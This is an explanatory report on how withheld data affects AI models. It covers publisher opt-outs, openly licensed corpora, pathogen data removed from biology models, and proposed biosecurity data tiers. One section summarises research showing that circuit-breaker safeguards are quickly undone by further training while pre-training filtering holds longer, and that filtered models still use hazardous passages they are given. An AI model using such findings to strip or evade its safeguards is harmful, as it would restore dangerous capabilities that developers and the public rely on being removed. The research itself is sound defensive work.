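Fan and colleagues also added refused pages back, one field at a time, during the last stage of training. Neither news pages nor mathematics and science pages made a consistent difference. Pages from nine medical sites seemed to help, but only in the longer of two training runs.

| Test | Total training | Without medical sites | With medical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
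| PubMedQA (questions from biomedical research) | 100 billion tokens | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Pinocchio (health and science claims) | 100 billion tokens | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Pinocchio | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5% | 46.9% |

PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points means eight more correct answers. Adding mathematics and science pages instead of medical ones also raised the last score, to 45.6%, so part of that gain may be chance. The measured medical loss is small and uncertain, but there is good reason to expect some loss.

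The nine medical sites, which include WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association, hold about 10 billion tokens. The ten largest news sites that Fan and colleagues removed hold only about 1 billion. Medical facts are also less likely to survive elsewhere. If k sites carry a fact, and each refuses crawlers with probability p independently of the others, the chance that a developer loses the fact altogether is

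P = p^k

If each site independently has a 30% chance of being withheld, a fact that appears on only one site has a 30% chance of disappearing from the training data, while a fact on five sites has a 0.24% chance. An election result is unlikely to disappear because hundreds of sites report it, but a rare drug interaction may appear in only two articles from one publisher, which could remove both with a single decision. Scores on general tests would hardly change, because removing 10 billion tokens takes out only about 0.2% of the 4.5 trillion in the filtered dataset.

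Developers can avoid some of the loss. One of the nine sites is BioMed Central, whose articles have open licences and are also in PubMed Central, a public archive that offers bulk downloads. A developer can respect the site's ban on crawlers and still get most of its articles legally.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove all medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they dropped whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The largest models did about as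 well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Opt-outs would not remove a subject this thoroughly, because publishers can withdraw their own pages but not every mention of a disease on other people's. More important here, the medical gap widened as the models grew. If the gap also widens with model size when only part of the material on a subject is removed, tests on small models will underestimate what large ones lose.

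### Training only on openly licensed text

Developers who respect opt-outs can still use pages whose owners have said nothing. A stricter rule would allow only text in the public domain or under a licence permitting any use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code, parliamentary debates, old books and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. It excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use, and sources that seemed to have put an open licence on somebody else's work.

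They first trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on other openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model scored highest on ARC and on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, but did significantly worse than the FineWeb model on three tests of common sense.

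Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half the tests, and was especially good at programming. Most of those models date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the second Comma model on most tests. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the licences from that of training on 18 times as many tokens, but the two are connected, because a developer who needs permission for everything can't find 36 trillion different tokens.

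Comma's weakness on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, may be partly due to the many questions taken from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The Common Pile leaves WikiHow out because the site's licence forbids commercial use. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that WikiHow questions accounted for most of the HellaSwag gap between its own English-French models and others. But Comma also lagged on PIQA, a test of practical know-how, so it is probably weaker on everyday knowledge too. People write about hobbies and repairs on blogs and forums, and few of them add an open licence.

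The rule is much more restrictive for other languages, even German, which is one of the better supplied. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. DeepMind's results suggest training on about 20 tokens per weight, so this would be enough for a model with about 8 billion weights. Developers now use far more tokens per weight, and the smaller Apertus model was trained on almost 1,900.

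### What can replace the missing text?

The simplest substitute is to read the remaining text more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues estimated how much repetition is worth:

D′ = U·[1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. If Chinchilla's developers had lost half their data and trained on the remaining 0.7 trillion tokens twice, the result would have been equivalent to training on about 1.38 trillion fresh tokens, close to the original 1.4 trillion. After 16 passes, which the second Comma model reached for some sources, the text is as useful as about 10.6 times as much fresh text, rather than 16 times. Repetition can therefore make up for much of a general shortage of text, but it can't teach a model a fact that appeared only in the missing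 data.

A developer can also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. This works best when something outside the writing model supplies information or catches its mistakes. For example, a model can turn a textbook chapter into exercises, or write programs that the developer runs to see whether they work. Without such help, a model can write fluently about a clinical trial it has never read about, but it will make up the results. Models trained over several generations only on their predecessors' output also gradually lose rare words and facts, though keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

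Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can be very effective. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with only 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Qwen model. If the stronger model was trained on the withheld medical journals, distillation can also pass some of what it learned to the smaller model.

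But the owner of the stronger model can refuse too. Leading AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model for Tamil, illustrates how hard such terms are to follow. The model's developers let commercial models write the user's side of training conversations but not the replies. An audit then found that two public datasets they had used came from commercial models. One had a licence that allowed commercial use, although the licence of its source data did not. Kandpal and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out synthetic text, because it is unclear whether its makers can license it freely.

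In retrieval, a model looks up a document when someone asks a question. Fan and colleagues tested an easy version of this while checking their New York Times questions. DeepSeek's R1 answered 91.7% correctly from memory and 99.0% when given the article. The test was easy because R1 had written the questions itself and didn't have to find the right article among millions, as a real system would. Retrieval suits facts that change, such as the recommended dose of a drug, but it can't easily replace the broad familiarity with medicine that a model needs to judge what it has found. It also requires the publisher's cooperation for every lookup, whereas obtaining a copy for training requires it only once.

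### When will public text run out?

Restrictions matter more if developers are already using nearly all the text available. The best-known estimate is from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Its 2024 revision puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that training sets would reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers kept training models on more text than is strictly efficient. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

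Opt-outs on the scale of January 2025 would hardly change these dates. If training sets double every year, losing 8% of the stock brings the limit forward by about six weeks, and losing half of it by a year. Uncertainty about the size of the stock matters far more. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to end at the limit, because developers could turn to synthetic data, transfer skills from fields with plenty of data, or find methods that learn more from each token.

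### What nobody has tested

No one appears to have published matched models trained with and without the sites that refused access, at the scale of the largest 2026 models. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Training a second copy of the larger Apertus model would take 4,096 advanced chips about three months, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to the UK Biobank genomes, and the leading companies' models probably cost much more to train.

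Small models are a poor guide because they have so little knowledge to lose. On the New York Times questions, where guessing gets 25%, Fan and colleagues' model with all the data scored 28.9%, so it could lose fewer than four points. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.8%. Some of its advantage must come from working out answers it had never read, but a model at that level could still lose dozens of points. But the developers of the largest models can afford licences and substitutes that a university can't. It isn't clear which effect is larger, or how much of a gap in pretraining would remain after months of reinforcement learning.

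The opt-outs in these experiments are also nearly two years old. Since then, millions of sites have adopted Cloudflare's opt-outs, and some now block crawlers at the network level. Later opt-outs could remove more text than the 8% that Fan and colleagues tested, and different text.

Finally, the experiments removed a site's old pages along with its new ones. A developer that obeys robots.txt only when crawling will keep the old copies but miss everything the site publishes later. Its model could do well on all the medical tests described here and still recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

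## Would restricting pathogen data make biological AI safer?

Some biosecurity researchers want to keep certain data on viruses away from most people who train AI models. This would deliberately cause the kind of knowledge loss that AI developers see as a drawback when publishers withhold medical articles. A model that predicts how mutations affect a virus could help scientists update a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

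In the two best-documented cases, biology models trained without viral data predicted the effects of viral mutations poorly but did well on most other tests. This is good evidence that missing data can weaken a model. It is much less informative about whether a government could keep the right data from everyone, because a lot of it is already public.

### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

ESM3, built by the US company EvolutionaryScale, learns from proteins much as a language model learns from text. In 2024 the company published the weights of a small version, ESM3-open. Before training it, the company filtered out sequences found only in viruses and those from the pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government regulates. This removed 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the total.

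EvolutionaryScale also trained a second model on the unfiltered data, with the same amount of computing power. It compared the two using laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Each model ranked the mutations by how harmful they should be, and the company checked that order against the measured one:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

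| Test | All data | Without viral data |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins (ρ, 28 sets of measurements) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins (ρ, 189 sets of measurements) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about the specific protein, also scores about 0.17 on the viral mutations. So the filtered model had learned essentially nothing about how these viral proteins evolve. But it could still predict their shapes nearly as well as the other model, probably because viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins.

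The unfiltered model was not very good with viruses either. An older statistical method beat both versions on the viral mutations, so filtering the data would hinder a user with other tools less than the table suggests.

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA by the Arc Institute in California and its partners. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

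In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues checked the effect of excluding the viruses using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Perplexity is 4 for a model that guesses at random among the four DNA letters and 1 for a perfect model. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its predictions also had no correlation with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people, although it was competitive with leading models on bacterial and human proteins. BioNews reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when researchers asked it to write genomes for excluded viruses.

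Brixi and colleagues do not report an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so their results can't show exactly how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. ESM3's unfiltered version also did worse on viruses than on other proteins, which suggests that viruses are hard for these models even without filtering. But a complete lack of correlation in a model that does well elsewhere is difficult to explain unless the missing data contributed.

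Leaving pathogen data out of one model's training protects much less if anyone can download that data, because training the model on it later can restore part of the lost ability.

### A language model that never read about biothreats

General-purpose chatbots learn biology from text instead of DNA. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous text before training would keep such a model from learning its contents. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens apiece. One was trained on the unfiltered text, and the others on filtered versions of it.

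The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a second version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and put back those it judged harmless, which were almost half of them. This reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

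O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed by an alternative technique called circuit breaking.

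The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to undo each safeguard with further training. Earlier safeguards for published models typically fail after a few hundred steps, whereas the filtered models held up for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the training text had nothing to do with biology, so a company could disable it just by adapting a model to its own documents.

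The filtered model did not do visibly worse on tests of other school and university subjects, reading or everyday reasoning. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of these tests because they overlap too much with the material removed. The results therefore don't show what vaccine researchers would lose by using the filtered model, though their loss would probably be the greatest.

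Filtering also failed when the model could look things up. Filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions about biothreats when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They note that if the information is easy to search for, the model adds little danger, because a person could find it without the model.

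University of Oxford (2025) quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." This claim goes further than the experiment, which tested only factual knowledge, one part of what someone would need to cause harm, and found resistance up to a certain amount of further training. The models were also small. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text suggest that filtering reduces knowledge of the target subject more in large models than in small ones, which would make it a more effective safeguard as models grow. But a very capable model might work out some of what it never read.

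### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

In both experiments, developers chose to leave out data they could have used. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data before it reaches developers. Much of the detail is in a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

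The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what an AI model could learn from the data. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Tier | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
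| BDL-2 | How viruses that threaten animals spread and survive | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approved uses, on a secure research platform |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users screened in advance, on a platform with the closest monitoring |

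The rules would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

Most of the concern is about functional data, the measurements that link a genetic sequence to what it does in an organism, and these belong in the upper tiers. But BDL-1 is broader than "narrow" suggests, since it may include new genomes of viruses that infect anything from wheat to people. Many plant scientists who now download such genomes anonymously would have to identify themselves, much as GISAID users do.

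Researchers who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights off the platform. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that secure platforms have been shown to work mainly outside large-scale AI training, and that some other tools they list are not ready. For example, hidden markers for tracing a leaked sequence to its source are hard to preserve when someone edits the sequence.

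UK Biobank was using software from DNAnexus, a platform cited as evidence that secure access can work, when its participants' records leaked. The leak shows how much a platform's security depends on the people running it, but not that the software was at fault, because UK Biobank wasn't checking exports.

News coverage has exaggerated the support for this framework. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers endorsed an earlier appeal, made after a conference on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The appeal called for controls on access to data, but the framework's five tiers came later.

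### Who would classify the data?

Bloomfield and colleagues designed their system partly in response to how the United States has overseen research. NIH funds biology research and writes many of its safety rules, but leaves universities to enforce them on their own scientists. Some important rules apply only to institutions that NIH funds. Scientists who want controlled genetic data can wait months for a committee's decision, which is difficult or impossible to appeal.

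They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would specify which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong in each tier, and revise these rules regularly. The rules would apply to companies as well as universities.

A laboratory would follow these steps:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies the project with a simple tool supplied by the Board.
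2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The Board, or a smaller group of its members, reviews the most worrying types of experiment itself.
4. A scientist who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

Classifying a project before it starts is sensible, because a scientist who learns only at the end that the data are restricted may already have shared them. The deadline is also an improvement on current practice, although the proposal doesn't give a number of days. Congress would help pay for a secure platform so that small laboratories could comply, and user fees could cover its running costs. If Congress failed to act, NIH or its foreign equivalents could make a first version of the rules a condition of their grants.

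### Why control data instead of computing?

Building a biology model takes computing power, software and data. Computing power is available to rent, and much of the software is free. Evo 2's developers, for instance, have published its weights, code and training data. Functional data on a dangerous virus are much harder to get, because someone has to grow or imitate the virus safely and measure what it does, which takes specialised staff and facilities. The number of laboratories that can do this is limited, and far smaller than the number of people who can fine-tune a model.

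The main reason to control pathogen data is that good biological datasets are scarce. National Academies reviewers expect biological AI to keep depending on large datasets, and *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* notes that good ones are rare outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. If a particular AI ability needs data that only twenty laboratories can produce, agreements with those laboratories could limit that ability more effectively than trying to monitor every user of a cloud service.

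Bloomfield and colleagues also expect some benefits for openness. A developer can publish a model with less worry if outsiders can't easily obtain the data needed to restore an ability it lacks. Data prepared for the tiers would also have to follow common standards, which would make them easier to combine for approved work. Judd similarly complains that American biological data sit in incompatible collections, and sees this as a problem for both science and security.

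The current alternative is for each developer to decide alone, and their decisions have differed. Unlike Evo 2's developers, the developers of a model for studying viruses kept those that infect humans in its training data, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. They judged the risk to be low, partly because such viruses made up only 0.2% of the training set. Each choice is defensible for the model concerned, but neither prevents another developer from training on all the available data.

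Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of the *Science* article, told Axios that people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, so governments should prepare for the worst case even if they can't say when it might happen. That is a fair reason to act before a disaster, but it would justify restricting almost any data unless someone also estimates how much harm each restriction would do and how much danger it would remove.

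### Could sequences alone be enough?

The upper BDL tiers are based on the assumption that functional data matter most. The reasoning is that cells, and especially whole animals, are so complicated and variable that it is hard to predict from a virus's genome how contagious or harmful the virus will be, so a model would need measurements to link the genome to those traits.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences alone. Several existing models use only sequences to predict how well viral variants will do. Genome language models have also designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to *From prompts to genomes*, some of these differ substantially from any known virus.

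The bacteriophage result doesn't settle the question, because bacteriophages are harmless to people and much simpler than most human viruses, and many of their genomes were available for training. *From prompts to genomes* also warns that a plausible sequence may not work, since a viral genome has to be packaged correctly and suit its host. Even a working virus would not necessarily be more dangerous.

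The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 support the lowest restricted tier, BDL-1, better than the tiers with the strictest controls. Both models became worse at viruses because their developers removed viral sequences and structures, the kind of data in BDL-1, but public databases already hold many sequences that would belong in that tier. Neither experiment tested a model that had the sequences but lacked functional data. The case for controlling functional data is plausible, but it rests mostly on biological reasoning.

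Researchers could test this the way EvolutionaryScale tested its filter. They would train matched models with and without functional data and compare them on viruses that pose no danger to people. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for experiments of this general kind, and it would make sense to run them before building expensive platforms for the upper tiers.

### Old data and countries that don't join

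A rule for new data leaves everything published before it in circulation. Its supporters reply that nobody can recall those copies anyway, and that biologists are producing data faster every year. How quickly the rule would take effect depends on that growth. Suppose the total amount of functional data doubles every T years, and laboratories that follow the rule produce a share s of the new data. After t years, the controlled share of all the data would be

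C = s·(1 − 2^(−t/T))

If the total amount of data doubles every three years and every country joins, the rule would cover half of the data after three years and about 88% after nine. If only 60% of new data came from laboratories that follow the rule, the rule would cover about 53% after nine years. These figures are invented because nobody has published a reliable count.

The formula also leaves out differences in how useful data are. New measurements of a well-studied virus may add little to what anyone can already download. For a newly discovered virus, or a property that nobody has measured before, there may be no older data to use instead. A rule for new data would therefore protect most against risks that don't exist yet, which is a reason to adopt it early but also makes its benefit hard to demonstrate.

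Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They argue that no country gains from the spread of these abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as an example of countries agreeing on how to handle data. But that project's members agreed to publish data, and a single government could not have undermined the result by refusing. If countries agree to restrict data instead, one well-equipped country that publishes everything can undo much of the benefit.

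Many governments already want more control over pathogen data, but for reasons other than AI safety. *When science meets sovereignty* (Strobeyko, 2026) describes a growing number of states that use access and benefit-sharing laws to claim rights over the sequences of pathogens found on their territory. Developing countries that want users to register, so that companies can be made to share vaccines or profits, could accept something like BDL-1 without caring much about AI. They would be harder to persuade to accept the upper tiers, which could shut out their own scientists if the only approved platforms were in rich countries.

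Restrictions might also make foreign models harder to assess if each government keeps its pathogen data on its own platform. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do when its developers trained it on private or state-controlled data.

### How the tiers might have worked in January 2020

Covid-19 is a useful test case because scientists shared data on the new virus quickly and openly. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers what the BDL tiers might have changed. The first genome became public on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Much of this work would have fallen into BDL-3 or even BDL-4, by the post's estimate.

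The outbreak exemption should have lifted those restrictions, but it is unclear when. On 10 January, China had reported only a few dozen cases, and an expert panel could reasonably have hesitated to call the outbreak significant. If the exemption had depended on the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency, it would have come on 30 January, 20 days after the first genome. If it had depended on the organization calling the outbreak a pandemic, it would have come on 11 March, 61 days after the genome.

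Moderna and NIH settled on the sequence for their vaccine on 13 January, three days after the genome came out. They mainly needed the genome, which would have been in BDL-1, and a large vaccine company would probably have had an account already. If registered users had received access automatically, the delay might have been trivial, but a three-day wait for approval would have doubled the time they took to settle on a sequence.

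They also relied on a way of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had worked out years earlier on related coronaviruses. The exemption covers data on the pathogen causing the outbreak. If the tiers had existed at the time and some of that earlier work had been restricted, the exemption would not have released it. Officials would also need to open data on the pathogen's close relatives.

Smaller groups would have had more trouble than Moderna. Many scientists who had never worked on coronaviruses switched to them in early 2020, and they would have been applying for access at the same time as everyone else, possibly to committees that had not yet met. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, an average of about 40,000 a day. Most delays to a single laboratory would not have delayed vaccination, but a rule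 that delayed it by even a few days could lead to a very large number of deaths.

The post calls for an exemption from the tiers that works without long deliberation while a virus is spreading. Restrictions could lift automatically when certain signs appear, such as infections passing between people in more than one country, and a panel could restore them later. But any data released in the meantime would stay public. The WHO also reports dozens of outbreaks a year, so a trigger that is too sensitive would leave very little restricted. A compromise would be to give every qualified laboratory immediate access on the platform at the first sign of an outbreak, and reserve open publication for outbreaks that are clearly serious.

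### Can officials draw the lines consistently?

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because different committees can answer differently. But their own tiers depend on whether data is "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn certain things, which is arguably harder to predict. A virologist may have a good idea of what an experiment will do to a virus, but hardly anyone can say what an AI model will learn from one dataset, especially when it is combined with others.

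They answer that the tiers are a first draft, which the Board would translate into objective rules. A rule based on the virus family and the amount of data would be easy to apply but would lead to obvious mistakes. The same family often includes viruses that infect people and viruses that infect only animals, so a study of bird flu in poultry could belong in BDL-2 or BDL-3 depending on how the Board described the family. A fixed data threshold could also encourage laboratories to publish in small pieces, unless the Board counted the pieces together, as under the US rule on bulk personal data.

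Appeals and deadlines would limit the damage from a bad decision, but they wouldn't help the Board decide which data to restrict. Without experiments that show which data give models which abilities, the Board would mostly rely on expert opinion. That is still better than having each committee invent its own standard.

### Controlling models or DNA orders instead

Governments could also leave the data unrestricted and control who uses the finished models. Carter and Butchello propose this for biological AI in a January 2026 report for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The report, summarised in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), sorts models into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest models, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and work under their institution's oversight.

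Developers can provide such access through a website without giving away the weights. They can then watch how people use the model, refuse certain requests and change the rules if a new danger appears. AlphaFold 3's web server, for example, doesn't make predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. Data controls are much less flexible, because a new rule about data can't affect a model that has already learned from it.

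But control over a model lasts only as long as its developer keeps the weights private, and many biological models come from academics who have good reasons to publish them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on academic promotion committees, says these committees have only recently begun to give credit for open software and would probably not value a restricted-access model in the same way. A laboratory that restricted access would also have to pay to host the model long after its grant had ended.

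The two methods can work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous text, then give it access to a protected database when a trusted user needs it. They found that a filtered model can still use a passage it is given. This is a weakness in a published model, but it becomes useful if the company controls who sees the passage. Vaccine researchers would keep most of the benefit, and other users would have a model that wasn't trained on the material.

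DNA synthesis screening comes later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical DNA. The design can't infect anyone before that step. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This has a large advantage over controls on data or models, because it applies no matter how the customer produced the design.

Screening has gaps too. Some suppliers don't screen, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. Screening also depends on similarity to known sequences, and *From prompts to genomes* notes that similarity is a less reliable guide when a design is very new. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that screening software had missed some toxins redesigned by AI, and the software's makers then updated it. Screening will probably need such updates for as long as design tools keep improving.

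If a government could adopt only one of these measures, synthesis screening would be the best choice. It protects against people who use old data, foreign models or no AI at all, and it places no burden on most scientists who only analyse data. Data controls are more useful as a second layer, against someone who finds a supplier that doesn't screen.

### What governments and funders have done

Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, and that leading developers were making their best guess. In May, Judd still described managed access to federal biological data as a proposal.

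Most existing American measures deal with organisms, experiments or orders for DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding in countries of concern for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. He also paused funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. This affects data indirectly, because experiments that aren't run produce none. In the same order, he told officials to revise or replace a 2024 framework for DNA synthesis screening. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration said that institutions with federal research money should have to use suppliers that screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed screening rules for the EU.

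NIH could introduce a version of the tiers through its grants, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. But NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy covers only human data. Under that draft, a viral sequence from a patient would need controlled access only if the file also contained the patient's own data. Meanwhile, the White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets to speed up research.

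## What do access restrictions cost research?

Restricting pathogen data would slow some useful research, and anyone arguing for restrictions has to weigh that loss. Economists have measured such losses well in only a few cases. When the company Celera put conditions on the use of human genes it had sequenced, later research on those genes fell by very roughly a quarter, and some of the drop persisted after the conditions ended. When the US government made satellite images cheaper, scientists published much more research using them, especially in poorer countries. The evidence is weaker for medical records, which most holders restrict to protect privacy, and consists largely of reports of long waits for access.

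### Why simple comparisons mislead

If scientists publish half as many papers from a restricted dataset as from an open one, the restriction may be the reason. But the restricted data may also be newer, harder to analyse or less interesting.

In an early comparison, *Genomics and Privacy*, Greenbaum and colleagues compared the International Cancer Genome Consortium, which requires approval for access to some of its data, with the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers deposit their own data. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, an account of the consortium's access office, objected that the two projects were too different to compare, and that Greenbaum and colleagues had counted visitors to the Personal Genome Project's website against research projects approved by the consortium.

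Studies that never happened are even harder to count. In *Data Access and Usage Practices Across a Cohort of Researchers*, a survey at a children's hospital, one respondent described trying to compare local patients with data for the whole province of British Columbia. After years without progress, the respondent said, "we just gave up and moved on to other things". The study is on record only because a team member answered the survey. A scientist who hears that the process takes years and never applies won't appear in any data holder's files. But the team did move on to other work, so science lost less than the study's full value.

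A good comparison needs data of similar value that became accessible at different times, for reasons unrelated to their value. Such cases are rare.

### The genes Celera sequenced first

Celera started in 1998, aiming to sequence the human genome faster than the public Human Genome Project. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft. Until the public project sequenced them, 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, were available only from Celera.

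Academics could use these genes for free in non-commercial research but could not pass the data on. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the genes would be public within two years. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) estimates in three ways how these terms affected later research. The first compares Celera's genes with 2,851 others that also became available in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

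Celera's terms can't explain all of this difference. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how many papers scientists had already published on each gene by 2000, the gap fell from 0.88 papers to 0.33.

Her second test compares each gene with itself before and after it became public:

effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

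F₀ and F₁ are the average numbers of papers a year on the freed genes, before and after they were freed. O₀ and O₁ are the averages for other genes in the same years. Comparing each gene with itself removes lasting differences in how interesting genes are to researchers. Subtracting the change for other genes removes the effect of anything that influences all genes, such as a rise in research funding. By this method, Celera's terms reduced the number of papers on each gene by about 0.11 a year, when the average gene had 0.24.

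The third test covers only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year. The genes sequenced in 2003 soon attracted about as many new papers a year as those sequenced in 2002, but for years scientists knew less about which traits and diseases they affect. The results are consistent with an extra year under Celera's terms causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

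Williams puts the loss at 20–30%, a fair middle figure for a wide range. Her estimates adjusted for differences between genes range from about 12% to 45% for papers and are a little over 20% for diagnostic tests. She calculates that Celera's genes would have had 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if they had matched other genes, but this uses the unadjusted gap. Her adjusted estimates would give increases of about 550 papers and 24 tests.

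Academic research suffered even though academics had free access to Celera's data. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on passing data on stopped her from sharing them with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to turn their work into a product, which would have required a licence. To get one, they would have had to describe their idea to Celera, which made genetic products itself. Some of the loss may be due to patents that Celera was seeking on the same genes rather than to its terms of access.

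The world may still have been better off with Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date forward to 2003 after Celera appeared. Getting most of the genome even a year sooner could outweigh the harm of temporarily restricting access to 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to make its data public might have worked better than letting it charge for access.

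### Who used Landsat when it became cheaper

In 1985, the US government handed its Landsat satellite programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and forbade buyers to share them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images. A typical study looked at three places. Measuring change in all three would take at least six images, two of each place, so the minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or much less if a colleague already had the images.

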